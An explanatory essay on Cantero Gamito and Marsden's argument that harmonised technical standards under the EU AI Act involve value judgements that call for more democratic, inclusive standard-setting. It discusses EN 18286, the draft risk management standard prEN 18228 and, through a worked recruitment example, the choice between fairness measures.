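# Cantero Gamito and Marsden on Standards and Co-Regulation in the EU AI Act

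## How do technical standards carry the AI Act's obligations?

In 2024 the legal scholars Marta Cantero Gamito and Christopher Marsden published "Artificial intelligence co-regulation? The role of standards in the EU AI Act" in the International Journal of Law and Information Technology. They focus on standards because the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, states many of its duties in broad terms and relies on private organisations for the technical detail. They argue that some of this detail involves decisions about values.

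The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the firms that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name. Some systems count as high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Others count as high-risk because they are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery.

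Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act contains no figure for how accurate a CV-sorting tool has to be and no method for measuring it.

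This way of writing laws dates from 1985, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Under what became known as the New Approach, legislators limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. For example, the law requires that small parts of toys must not choke young children, and a standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder into which no part may fit. The AI Act applies the same model to health and safety, but also to fundamental rights, for which nobody has a comparable test.

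### From request to citation

A harmonised standard is a European standard written to support an EU law after the Commission issues a formal decision called a standardisation request. For AI, the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. It sent the first request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC were free to refuse but accepted, and by September 2024 they were reporting significant delays.

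The Commission then started again with a new request, partly to match the final text of the Act. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas. Eight are subjects of the essential requirements (counting accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately), and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law. Technical documentation has no area of its own, so CEN-CENELEC have to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. CEN-CENELEC also missed the new deadline of 31 August 2025, which was about ten weeks after the decision.

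The request also requires each standard to include, where applicable, testing procedures and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. Each standard must have an annex, called Annex Z, that shows which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act and which requirements the standard doesn't cover. This matters because the legal benefit of a standard extends only to the requirements it covers.

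JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, who comment on the text but do not write it. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every existing draft. The Commission reported that the main problems were the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

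A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when any interested party can send comments. The national members of CEN-CENELEC then vote on the final text. According to Longterm Wiki, some AI standards may now skip this vote if the enquiry goes well.

Next the Commission assesses the resulting standard. For AI it has chosen its own staff for this, from the AI Office (the department that supervises the Act) and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. They use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should be coherent with EU law, avoid interpreting the legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources, which is an awkward criterion for a standard on quality management.

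If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Following the standard has no special effect under the Act until this publication, which lawyers call citation. After that, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This is known as a presumption of conformity.

### Voluntary standards with strong incentives

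The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on AI standards that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. The presumption is therefore rebuttable, but it puts the provider in a much better position than a rival that cannot point to a standard.

A provider does not have to use a standard. It may meet the essential requirements in another way if it can show how. If it has applied no harmonised standards, its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. The provider must therefore devise a method, document it and defend it, possibly to officials who are consulting the standard. This leaves providers, especially small companies, with little practical choice but to use the standard.

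Article 43 gives some firms another incentive to use standards, because doing so can determine whether the firm assesses its own system or a notified body does. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such checks. The table gives the rules and dates as amended by the European Parliament and Council in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

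| Type of high-risk AI system | Who assesses conformity | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body must be involved | 2 December 2027 |
| All other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law applies; where that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by using standards, it must also have applied standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's essential requirements | 2 August 2028 |

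A maker of facial recognition software therefore needs a complete set of standards to avoid an outside assessor. Recruitment software is assessed by its own provider with or without standards, but a standard still matters there because, with no notified body involved, it may be the only detailed set of criteria that anyone outside the firm helped write.

If suitable standards do not arrive, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption. It may do so if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable period. The missed August 2025 deadline arguably met the first condition, so the remaining question is what counts as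 a reasonable period.

In its reply to the Ombudsman's September 2025 inquiry, the European Commission wrote that "at this stage" it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 because, it said, standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It added that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. No AI standard had yet appeared in the Official Journal when it replied.

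### The quality management duty, step by step

Only one standard has completed the whole process so far. It concerns Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system with written policies and procedures for tasks such as testing, data management, monitoring a system after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. The 2026 amendment makes clear that the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size, but small firms must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

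The Commission's request permits the use of international standards only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. By May 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office had indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC had published this standard, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI, in December 2023, and adopting it would have saved a lot of work.

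The European Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the firm's own objectives. A company could conscientiously manage its AI risks in ISO's sense by focusing mainly on its reputation, while doing little for a job applicant whom its software wrongly rejects.

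BSI (2026), the British standards body, found plainer gaps when it compared Article 17 with the existing standards for a webinar in July 2026. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 to match the duties to plan for conformity assessment, report serious incidents and communicate with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain controls on data management, but a firm can choose which to apply. BSI favours a new standard and has a commercial interest in one, but readers can check these differences against the texts.

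JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2026). CEN-CENELEC approved the text in June 2026, according to its *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The standard applies to providers in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17.

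EN 18286 gives rise to a presumption of conformity because the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Publication by CEN-CENELEC alone did not create that presumption. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the decision as taking effect on 14 October 2026. Providers can now build their quality management systems on EN 18286 and expect to benefit from the presumption once Article 17 applies to them.

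The legal text is slightly unclear about whether the presumption extends to Article 17. Article 40(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment left this sentence unchanged and added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for both sections. The legislators evidently think the presumption can extend to Article 17, and the Commission's citation makes sense only on that reading. Amending Article 40(1) as well would probably have been clearer.

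EN 18286 is also limited in a more practical way, because it concerns the provider's organisation. A firm can have well-kept testing procedures and still sell a system that performs badly for some groups. Articles 14 and 15 set the requirements for human oversight and accuracy of the system itself, and the Commission has yet to cite standards for them.

### Late standards and the new dates

Those other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. They include those on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, so providers still lack cited standards for most of the Act's essential requirements. If the duties applied today, a biometric provider could not choose self-assessment.

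EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal, which gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps may take. At the same speed, a draft that entered public enquiry in early December 2026 would be cited in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before the Annex III duties begin. One example is weak evidence for a forecast, and a draft that is already further along or skips the formal vote could be cited sooner. Still, a two-week margin would leave firms little time to read the standard and change what they do.

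The margin would not exist under the original timetable. The Annex III duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by sixteen months. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. In explaining the postponement, the European Parliament and Council named the late standards first, but also cited missing common specifications and guidance and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but CEN-CENELEC were not responsible for all of them. The common specifications were missing because the Commission had decided not to write any.

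The postponement also has a long-term effect on which systems the Act covers. The amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant rules apply, it may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design remains unchanged. A later start date gives firms more time to qualify for this exemption. Many AI products change often enough that the exemption may not last, though providers have some reason to avoid significant changes.

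The amendment adds to the workload by obliging the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their own product laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not yet exist. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it if the work runs past that date. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of these models rely for now on a voluntary code of practice that carries no presumption of conformity.

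## What do Cantero Gamito and Marsden argue?

Cantero Gamito and Marsden came to the AI Act after years of work on rules that private bodies write. Cantero Gamito is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. She studies how well private regulation can deal with problems that affect social values and fundamental rights, according to *Harmonising consensus* (2026), the European University Institute's notice for a seminar she gave that April. She has also written about the Commission's decision to leave ETSI, the third European standards organisation, out of its request for AI standards. Marsden, of Monash University in Australia, has written about internet regulation for more than two decades. In his 2011 book, *Internet co-regulation*, he called co-regulation the defining feature of the internet in Europe.

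Cantero Gamito and Marsden state their thesis and recommendations in the abstract of the 2024 article. An earlier conference abstract and Marsden's talks and older publications show where several of the ideas came from.

### What co-regulation means

In their conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, Marsden and Cantero Gamito describe co-regulation as public and private actors sharing responsibility for drafting and enforcing rules. The EU once had a slightly narrower official definition. In the *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), the European Parliament, Council and Commission defined co-regulation as a mechanism by which a legislative act "entrusts the attainment of the objectives" to recognised parties such as companies, trade unions or campaign groups. In self-regulation, the same parties adopt guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves",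 without a law giving them the task.

Quality management for AI illustrates each. A firm that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 because its customers like it is taking part in self-regulation, since EU law attaches no benefit to that standard. EN 18286 is an example of co-regulation, because the Commission used its legal powers to request a standard on the subject and cited the finished text in the Official Journal in 2026. If the Commission wrote common specifications on the same subject, that would be direct state regulation.

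Cave and Marsden (2008), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, added that the state should be able to step in if a co-regulatory scheme misses its objectives, an element they took from an EU directive on audiovisual media. Article 41 gives the Commission this power for AI.

Because real schemes don't fit neatly into three categories, Marsden constructed a 12-point scale of self- and co-regulation in a 2012 article. It runs from schemes with almost no state involvement to bodies that governments closely control or support. The scale drew on a study for the European Commission in which Cave and Marsden examined 21 internet bodies. One was Second Life, a virtual world whose owner made its own rules. Another was NICAM, which classifies films and television in the Netherlands and had statutory backing for the industry funding it needed. Between these two were bodies that governments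 had discussed, recognised or helped to fund.

The AI Act belongs well towards the state end of such a scale. The Commission requests, checks and cites the standards, although CEN-CENELEC can refuse the work and providers can comply in other ways. It is hard to give the whole Act a single number because the voluntary code for general-purpose models works differently from the standards for high-risk systems.

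*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) similarly describes the design as "regulated self-regulation", also known as co-regulation. The label matters for Marsden, who wrote in 2012 that co-regulatory bodies clearly perform some functions of public policy but lack the legitimacy that regulation gets from statute and administrative law. He therefore welcomed signs that European courts were paying more attention to human rights when reviewing such arrangements. On this view, a committee that writes AI standards has a public role, and people can reasonably ask it to meet public standards of fairness and openness.

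The 2003 agreement gives an even stronger reason for caution, because in it the three EU institutions ruled out co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake" and where rules must apply uniformly in all member states. Both descriptions fit the AI Act rather well. This is not a legal objection to the Act, though, because the institutions made a new agreement, the *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2016), and Cave and Marsden reported that the 2003 text had never affected standards under the New Approach.

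That exception made more sense in 2003, when harmonised standards dealt with matters such as toy safety, than it does for AI. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the EU had never before used these standards, or the accompanying CE mark, to show compliance with fundamental rights. So the AI Act uses the exception for a purpose that the institutions probably did not have in mind.

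### The argument in steps

Cantero Gamito and Marsden present their case in continuous prose. It can be broken into these premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the AI Act, technical standards will define AI risks and the measures that reduce them.
2. Identifying risks, and deciding how much residual risk is acceptable, involves value judgements.
3. Technical experts may lack the competence to make those judgements.
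4. Societal groups have too little representation in standard-setting, and democratic oversight of it is weak.
5. Fundamental rights are therefore exposed.
6. Conclusion: standard-setting needs reform so that it becomes democratically legitimate, inclusive and interdisciplinary.

The people who write the standards accept something close to the first premise. In the slides *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, JTC 21 chair Hallensleben (2026) summed up the Act's rules for high-risk systems as "Broad requirements only", with the details to come from elsewhere.

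*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) overstates the point when it describes the Act as delegating decision-making authority "entirely" to standards organisations, because the Commission can reject their work. The Act itself also defines risk and lists the high-risk uses, and each provider still has to look for the risks of its own system. But the standards will determine how providers look for those risks and which tests count. This is enough to support the argument, provided that those choices involve values.

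The third and fourth premises are separate complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If JTC 21 recruited twenty excellent human rights lawyers, the committee would have more of the right knowledge, but nobody would have elected the lawyers or be able to remove them. A consumer group with a guaranteed seat could speak for the people AI systems affect and still struggle to judge a statistical test for bias. Either premise is enough to make a case for reform, but Cantero Gamito and Marsden need both to justify all the changes they recommend.

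To reach their conclusion, Cantero Gamito and Marsden must also assume that reforming the standards bodies is better than taking the decisions away from them. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* discusses the alternative, in which the Commission would itself issue guidance or common specifications on risk management. These would have more public legitimacy, and standards bodies could then work out the technical detail.

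In the conference abstract, Marsden and Cantero Gamito acknowledge some reasons for keeping private bodies involved: co-regulation can be flexible and adapt to fast-changing technology, and it brings in expert advice and industry participation.

Cave and Marsden had earlier explained in economic terms why industry's knowledge is valuable. Firms often know more than a regulator about what a rule will cost and achieve. A regulator can use that knowledge by letting firms help write the rules, but it must make them share it and stop them from writing rules that mainly suit themselves. A company that sells exam-scoring software, for instance, knows more about the software's typical errors than a Commission official does, but it also benefits from an easy test.

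### How the argument changed

Marsden and Cantero Gamito wrote the conference abstract while the Act was still a proposal. They listed the advantages of co-regulation and its risks: conflicts of interest, a lack of transparency and accountability, a lack of competence to assess human rights problems, and too much or too little regulation. Competence became a central question in the article's abstract, where they ask whether technical experts can set thresholds for acceptable residual risk.

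The legal framing changed too. In the earlier abstract they called the Act a "horizontal private product liability regime", with roots in European consumer law. That is slightly odd, because liability law determines who pays after a product has caused harm, while the Act mainly sets conditions for selling a system. "Product safety" would be closer. In the published abstract they instead emphasize fundamental rights and democratic legitimacy, which suits the Act better. It also makes their objection stronger, because people who are used to engineers deciding how strong a ladder should be may feel differently about engineers deciding how often software may wrongly reject a job applicant.

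Conflicts of interest are less prominent in the later version, where the main complaint is that some groups are missing from the committees. The two concerns overlap but can lead to different remedies. More seats for civil society would bring in missing groups, whereas a conflict of interest might call for disclosure rules or limits on how many people one company can send.

In the earlier abstract, Cantero Gamito and Marsden promised to critically evaluate co-regulation. By 2024 the final Act had kept the reliance on standards, and they turned to practical recommendations.

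### What the recommendations would require

Cantero Gamito and Marsden want stakeholders to take part continuously, in monitoring and refining standards as well as developing them. EU law already provides for some of this. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes the duty in Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, to "encourage and facilitate" effective participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. The European Commission also listed societal participation among the key elements of its first request for AI standards.

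Involving groups "continuously" requires more than this. A public enquiry lasts for a limited time, and a group that comments on a draft may have no money left when the committee revises the standard three years later. Groups would need long-term funding, and there would have to be a way for complaints about AI systems in use to reach the committee.

Marsden had seen the weaker form of participation sixteen years before the article on the AI Act. In a 2007 study of internet bodies, he and Cave found that involvement usually meant ad hoc consultation and comments through a website, rather than a formal role in management. PEGI, which sets age ratings for video games, had rejected direct input from players because it assumed its member companies already took players' views into account. Cave and Marsden also listed the democratic accountability of standards bodies among the issues for policymakers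 to assess.

There is also a technical reason to keep revising standards. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Act treats a system as compliant if it meets the specification, regardless of how the changes made to meet it affect the rest of the system. A provider might adjust a recruitment tool until men and women pass at similar rates, and in doing so make it less accurate for older applicants. If the standard contains no test for age, people will probably discover the problem only through experience.

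Cantero Gamito and Marsden also call for more transparent and inclusive methods of identifying risk. In practice, a committee would have to publish which risks it considered, where the suggestions came from, and why it left some out. A finished standard usually contains the requirements without the reasoning behind them, so outsiders have little basis for challenging it. Publishing the reasons would take little effort compared with the other proposals, though committee members might speak less freely if they expected outsiders to follow their discussions.

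Cantero Gamito and Marsden want a context-sensitive approach to risk, which is harder to achieve with the standards the Commission has ordered. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, observe that the Commission asked JTC 21 only for horizontal standards, which apply across all sectors. The same risk management standard will have to cover credit scoring and exam marking. It can require providers to consider who might suffer harm, but it can hardly list the ways an exam-marking system might treat dyslexic pupils unfairly. Context-specific rules would require either further standards for particular uses or a lot of judgement by providers.

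Cantero Gamito and Marsden also argue that risk assessment needs people with different skills. Marsden's earlier work gives some idea of which skills they might mean. A specialist in law and society, a media scholar and a computer scientist who acted as reviewer contributed to *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence* (Marsden and Meyer, 2019), a study for the European Parliament. Marsden and Meyer called this combination the bare minimum of expertise for their subject.

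A committee on AI in recruitment would presumably need employment lawyers and people who have hired staff, as well as engineers. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, reported that the Commission's draft request already required human rights expertise. Some critics considered this far from sufficient. A request can oblige CEN-CENELEC to include such experts, but somebody still has to pay for their time.

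Cantero Gamito and Marsden next recommend training, certification and surveillance. Training could apply to people who design and assess AI systems or oversee them at work. In an undated talk called *AI Co-regulation*, Marsden compared the strict regulation of trams, trains and airlines with the looser treatment of electric scooters, and asked how much training a pilot needs. He also called for co-regulatory codes "with teeth".

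The Act currently lets providers assess their own systems for most of the uses in Annex III. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make outside certification compulsory, because CEN-CENELEC cannot change the assessment procedure by writing a better standard. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation*, from December 2025, similarly calls for independent audits of high-risk systems.

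Surveillance, meaning official checks on products already on sale, depends on national authorities with enough staff, and several member states have been slow even to set theirs up. This part of the programme would cost governments much more than reforming committee membership, and it would help only if inspectors had sound criteria to apply.

### Local risks in a single market

Finally, Cantero Gamito and Marsden recommend that risk assessments reflect national contexts, languages, institutions and culture. Marsden (2011) had made a related point about the internet in *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book. He argued that co-regulatory schemes could not sustain themselves unless they responded to cultural environments and to national protections for free expression and children. Marsden and Meyer later warned that automated content moderation tools have limited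 accuracy where meaning depends on cultural cues.

This matters for high-risk AI such as recruitment software. German schools grade from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), and Polish schools do the reverse. Software that a provider had tested only on German applicants could rank Polish applicants in reverse order of their grades. High average accuracy across the EU might hide the problem, particularly if most of the test data came from larger countries.

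However, a harmonised standard is meant to let a provider follow it once and sell everywhere in the EU. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, describe the Act as a "uniform regulatory framework across the EU". If Poland could add its own accuracy threshold, a German firm that had followed the standard would have to prove compliance again to sell there, and the presumption of conformity would lose much of its value. Cave and Marsden warned in 2008 that differences between national schemes could fragment EU policy.

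The conflict is smaller if only the tests vary from country to country. A single European standard could require every provider to test its system on the languages, institutions and populations of the places where customers will use it. Providers would then follow the same rule in Germany and Poland, using different test data. The Act already has a similar requirement in Article 10, under which data sets must take account of the geographical and contextual setting in which a system is meant to operate, as far as its purpose requires. Article 27 obliges some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them.

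Local tests add to a firm's costs with each country it enters. A small firm might decide that Estonia or Malta is not worth the expense, so a rule meant to protect people there would leave them with fewer products. Shared test data, perhaps paid for by governments, would reduce this problem.

Differences in values are harder to accommodate than differences in school grades. Two countries could agree on every fact about a welfare fraud detector and still disagree about how many innocent people it may flag for each fraudster it catches. The national bodies that Marsden studied, such as the Dutch film classifiers, could follow their own public's views on such questions. A harmonised standard has to set one limit for all member states or leave the limit open. Leaving it open fits poorly with the Commission's request for criteria that an outsider can verify objectively.

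## Can standards experts decide how much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 of the AI Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must then, in order, reduce those risks through design "as far as technically feasible", add controls for risks they cannot design out, and give the organisations that use the system the information and training they need. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

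The Act does not define "acceptable" risk or specify who decides what qualifies. In practice the provider decides first, because it must do so before it can sell its system. A notified body or a national authority may disagree later.

Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, expects the acceptable level of risk to depend mainly on the state of the art, meaning what good current practice achieves. That gives providers a target. But if the best CV-sorting tool on the market wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants, a provider learns only that this error rate is achievable, not whether anyone should be selling such a tool.

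Tartaro points out in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, that EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to judge residual risk acceptable, and that they manage to do so. Standards in other fields also set exact limits. Finger paint for children, for example, may contain at most 0.2% of the preservative climbazole, and toxicologists have agreed on methods for working out such a figure. Tartaro asks why a standard could not likewise require an AI tool to miss fewer than 13.6% of melanomas, a figure taken from research on diagnostic errors. The reason is that choosing this limit means assuming AI should do at least as well as people before anyone uses it. That requirement might be too strict for a patient with no dermatologist nearby and too lenient for a hospital with several.

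This contrast is a little too sharp. The limit for finger paint also involves a value judgement about how much danger to a child is tolerable, but hardly anyone notices because nearly everyone agrees on it. Tartaro accepts that established fields have more agreement about values as well as better evidence. Experts can therefore set a limit when people largely agree on what they want from it, but people have not reached that agreement on non-discrimination.

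### Equal errors, unequal results

In an invented example, a company sells software that sorts job applications, and 500 people apply from each of two groups. Of these, 250 are qualified in group A and 100 in group B. The software accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
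| Unqualified applicants accepted | 25 of 250 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All applicants accepted | 225 of 500 (45%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The software makes errors at the same rate in both groups, yet an applicant from A is almost twice as likely to get through. This is unavoidable because each group's selection rate is 10% plus 70% of the share of its applicants who are qualified, which comes to 45% for A and 24% for B. More accurate software would widen the gap, since a perfect tool would select 50% of A and 20% of B.

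The company could equalise the selection rates instead. To select 45% of B, the software would have to accept 225 people from a group with only 100 qualified members. Even if it accepted all 100, it would also accept 125 of the 400 unqualified applicants, or 31%, compared with 10% in A. If the company cut A's rate to 24%, the software would accept 120 people and reject at least 130 of A's 250 qualified applicants, compared with 20 of 100 in B.

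As with the welfare fraud detector, people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the software discriminates. Someone who thinks equally qualified people should have equal chances will want equal error rates. Someone else may think the groups differ because of unequal schooling, or because past managers decided who counted as "qualified", and will care more about the selection rates. A standard that required either measure would favor one of these views. Tartaro uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's term "contestable" for words like "fair" and "acceptable", because how people apply them depends on their values.

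Gornet and Maxwell describe a real case of this, the dispute over COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Critics accused it of penalising African Americans by one measure of fairness, but it satisfied another. Even summarising inequality in a single figure involves a choice. In facial recognition, comparing error rates for the best-served and worst-served groups gives unstable results, while an average can hide a group for which the system works very badly.

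### What the draft standard does

The draft standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). That version requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, contains an almost identical sentence.

The draft prescribes a process. Management needs a policy for setting risk acceptance criteria, and the provider then sets them for individual residual risks and separately for the overall residual risk. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the results with its criteria, adds controls and evaluates the remaining risk. It keeps the records in a risk management file and continues to collect information after the product is on sale.

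The same software can pass one "objective" criterion and fail another. Suppose the company in the example decides that acceptance rates for qualified applicants may differ by no more than five percentage points, which its software satisfies. A competitor with identical software decides that no group's selection rate may be less than four-fifths of the highest, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. Its software fails, because the lower rate, 24%, is only about half the higher one, 45%. An auditor could check either criterion. Rules about how to set criteria could narrow the choice, for example by making a provider explain why it rejected a stricter measure, but the provider would still choose the final figure.

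The draft also has an annex on fundamental rights, which covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but adds no requirements. The binding process, however, applies to rights as well as to health and safety.

The Commission could object to providers setting their own risk criteria, since under its checklist a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. But it has cited the European version of ISO 14971 for medical devices, which also lets manufacturers set their own criteria, so the approach has a precedent. That precedent is weaker for rights, because the provider of a recruitment tool has nothing comparable to clinical investigations, with their agreed methods, for finding out how much unfairness is tolerable.

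### Why the experts held back

Gornet's interviews with members of JTC 21, held before this draft appeared, help to explain it. One member said that the committee would stay at a fairly general level and that people in the IT world believe "ethics cannot be standardised". A consumer representative said that fundamental rights should not be standardised either, because only democratically adopted laws should define them. People who think the task is impossible can therefore agree on the same cautious text as those who think the committee has no right to attempt it.

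Some of the experts thought standards could be useful without deciding what is right. They suggested that standards could create conditions in which companies make ethical decisions, or help companies prove that they have considered risks to rights. The draft standard prEN 18228 now has a similar aim.

Gornet concludes that standards bodies are "playing it safe" and producing documents so general that they resemble the ethics charters of a few years ago. The draft partly supports this criticism. It avoids the hard choice about acceptable levels, but its requirements for test plans, risk controls and records are much more specific than a charter's.

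Several of the experts therefore share Cantero Gamito and Marsden's doubt that standards experts are competent to set thresholds, and the committee has declined to set any on this subject. The interviews cannot show how common this view is across JTC 21, but the draft is strong evidence that it prevailed.

### Can standards cover rights at all?

Gornet and Maxwell think this restraint is right. They argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through technical standards, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to determine them. A threshold for unfairness would in effect permit some discrimination, and a company that met it could call its system "fair enough" and stop improving it. In their view, a standard can define the available fairness measures, so that everyone calculates them the same way, and describe how to carry out an impact assessment.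 It should not choose the definition of fairness for a particular use, set a threshold for unfairness, or specify how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

They are right that following a standard cannot prove that a system respects rights. The company in the example could follow prEN 18228 perfectly and still lose a discrimination case. But courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone sues. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection and can't easily learn the selection rates. The provider also needs to know how much risk is acceptable before it sells the system. Gornet acknowledges in her thesis that if judges decide what is acceptable, companies must still decide for themselves beforehand, and the two answers may differ.

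Some scholars go further and hold that no level of risk to a right is acceptable. This is hard to apply to recruitment, because every method, including review by a human manager, will unfairly reject some applicants whether or not anyone sets an acceptable level of risk.

A more practical concern in Gornet's thesis is that rights law and product safety law apply different tests. Rights law usually requires the option that restricts a right least, while product safety law accepts any product that meets a set threshold. A recruitment tool could meet that threshold even though a less discriminatory version would have cost little more. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. A provider that stops reducing risks as soon as it meets its own criterion may therefore fail to comply.

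In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) are more optimistic about standards, mainly because they focus on measurement. AI is hard to test because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, its behaviour depends on data the provider may not control, and updates can make old results useless. They propose that standards treat a test as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even when individual outputs differ. Laboratories would report confidence intervals and the variation between runs.

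This would help with the hiring example, where the 80% acceptance rate for qualified members of B comes from only 100 people. If the applicants are a random sample, the true rates for qualified people in the two groups could differ by about nine percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence level. Qualified members of B could therefore be at a real disadvantage even though the measured rates are equal. A statistician can calculate this and say how many more applicants the company should test. Deciding whether the remaining doubt is small enough to start selling is again a value judgement, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

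Bisconti and Galisai want a second layer of standards to set the levels themselves. General standards would define methods and evidence, and profiles for particular sectors would add thresholds. A profile for clinical software could require a minimum rate of correctly identified patients and reliable confidence estimates across demographic groups. This division is sensible where a sector already has targets. But there is no agreement on whether recruitment software should have equal error rates or equal selection rates across groups, so a committee writing a recruitment profile would face the question that JTC 21 avoided. Its members might know more about hiring, but they would need some authority to choose. In any case, the Commission has requested only general standards.

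### Who makes the choice instead?

If the standard doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, whoever assesses conformity has to decide it. Tartaro finds the same problems of legitimacy and accountability "replicated at a lower level" there. A cautious provider and a permissive one could set very different limits and both formally comply. Providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity, so the same company sets the criterion, runs the test and declares the result acceptable.

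Tartaro's remedy is for legislators to amend the Act's documentation rules to require a "Compliance Case", modelled on the safety cases that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. In it, the provider would describe the difficult decisions it faced, the alternatives it considered, the values in conflict, the evidence and its weaknesses, and its reasons for the final trade-off. Standards would set the document's structure and the accepted ways of producing evidence. In the hiring example, the company would have to state that it knew about the 45% and 24% selection rates and explain why it chose equal error rates anyway.

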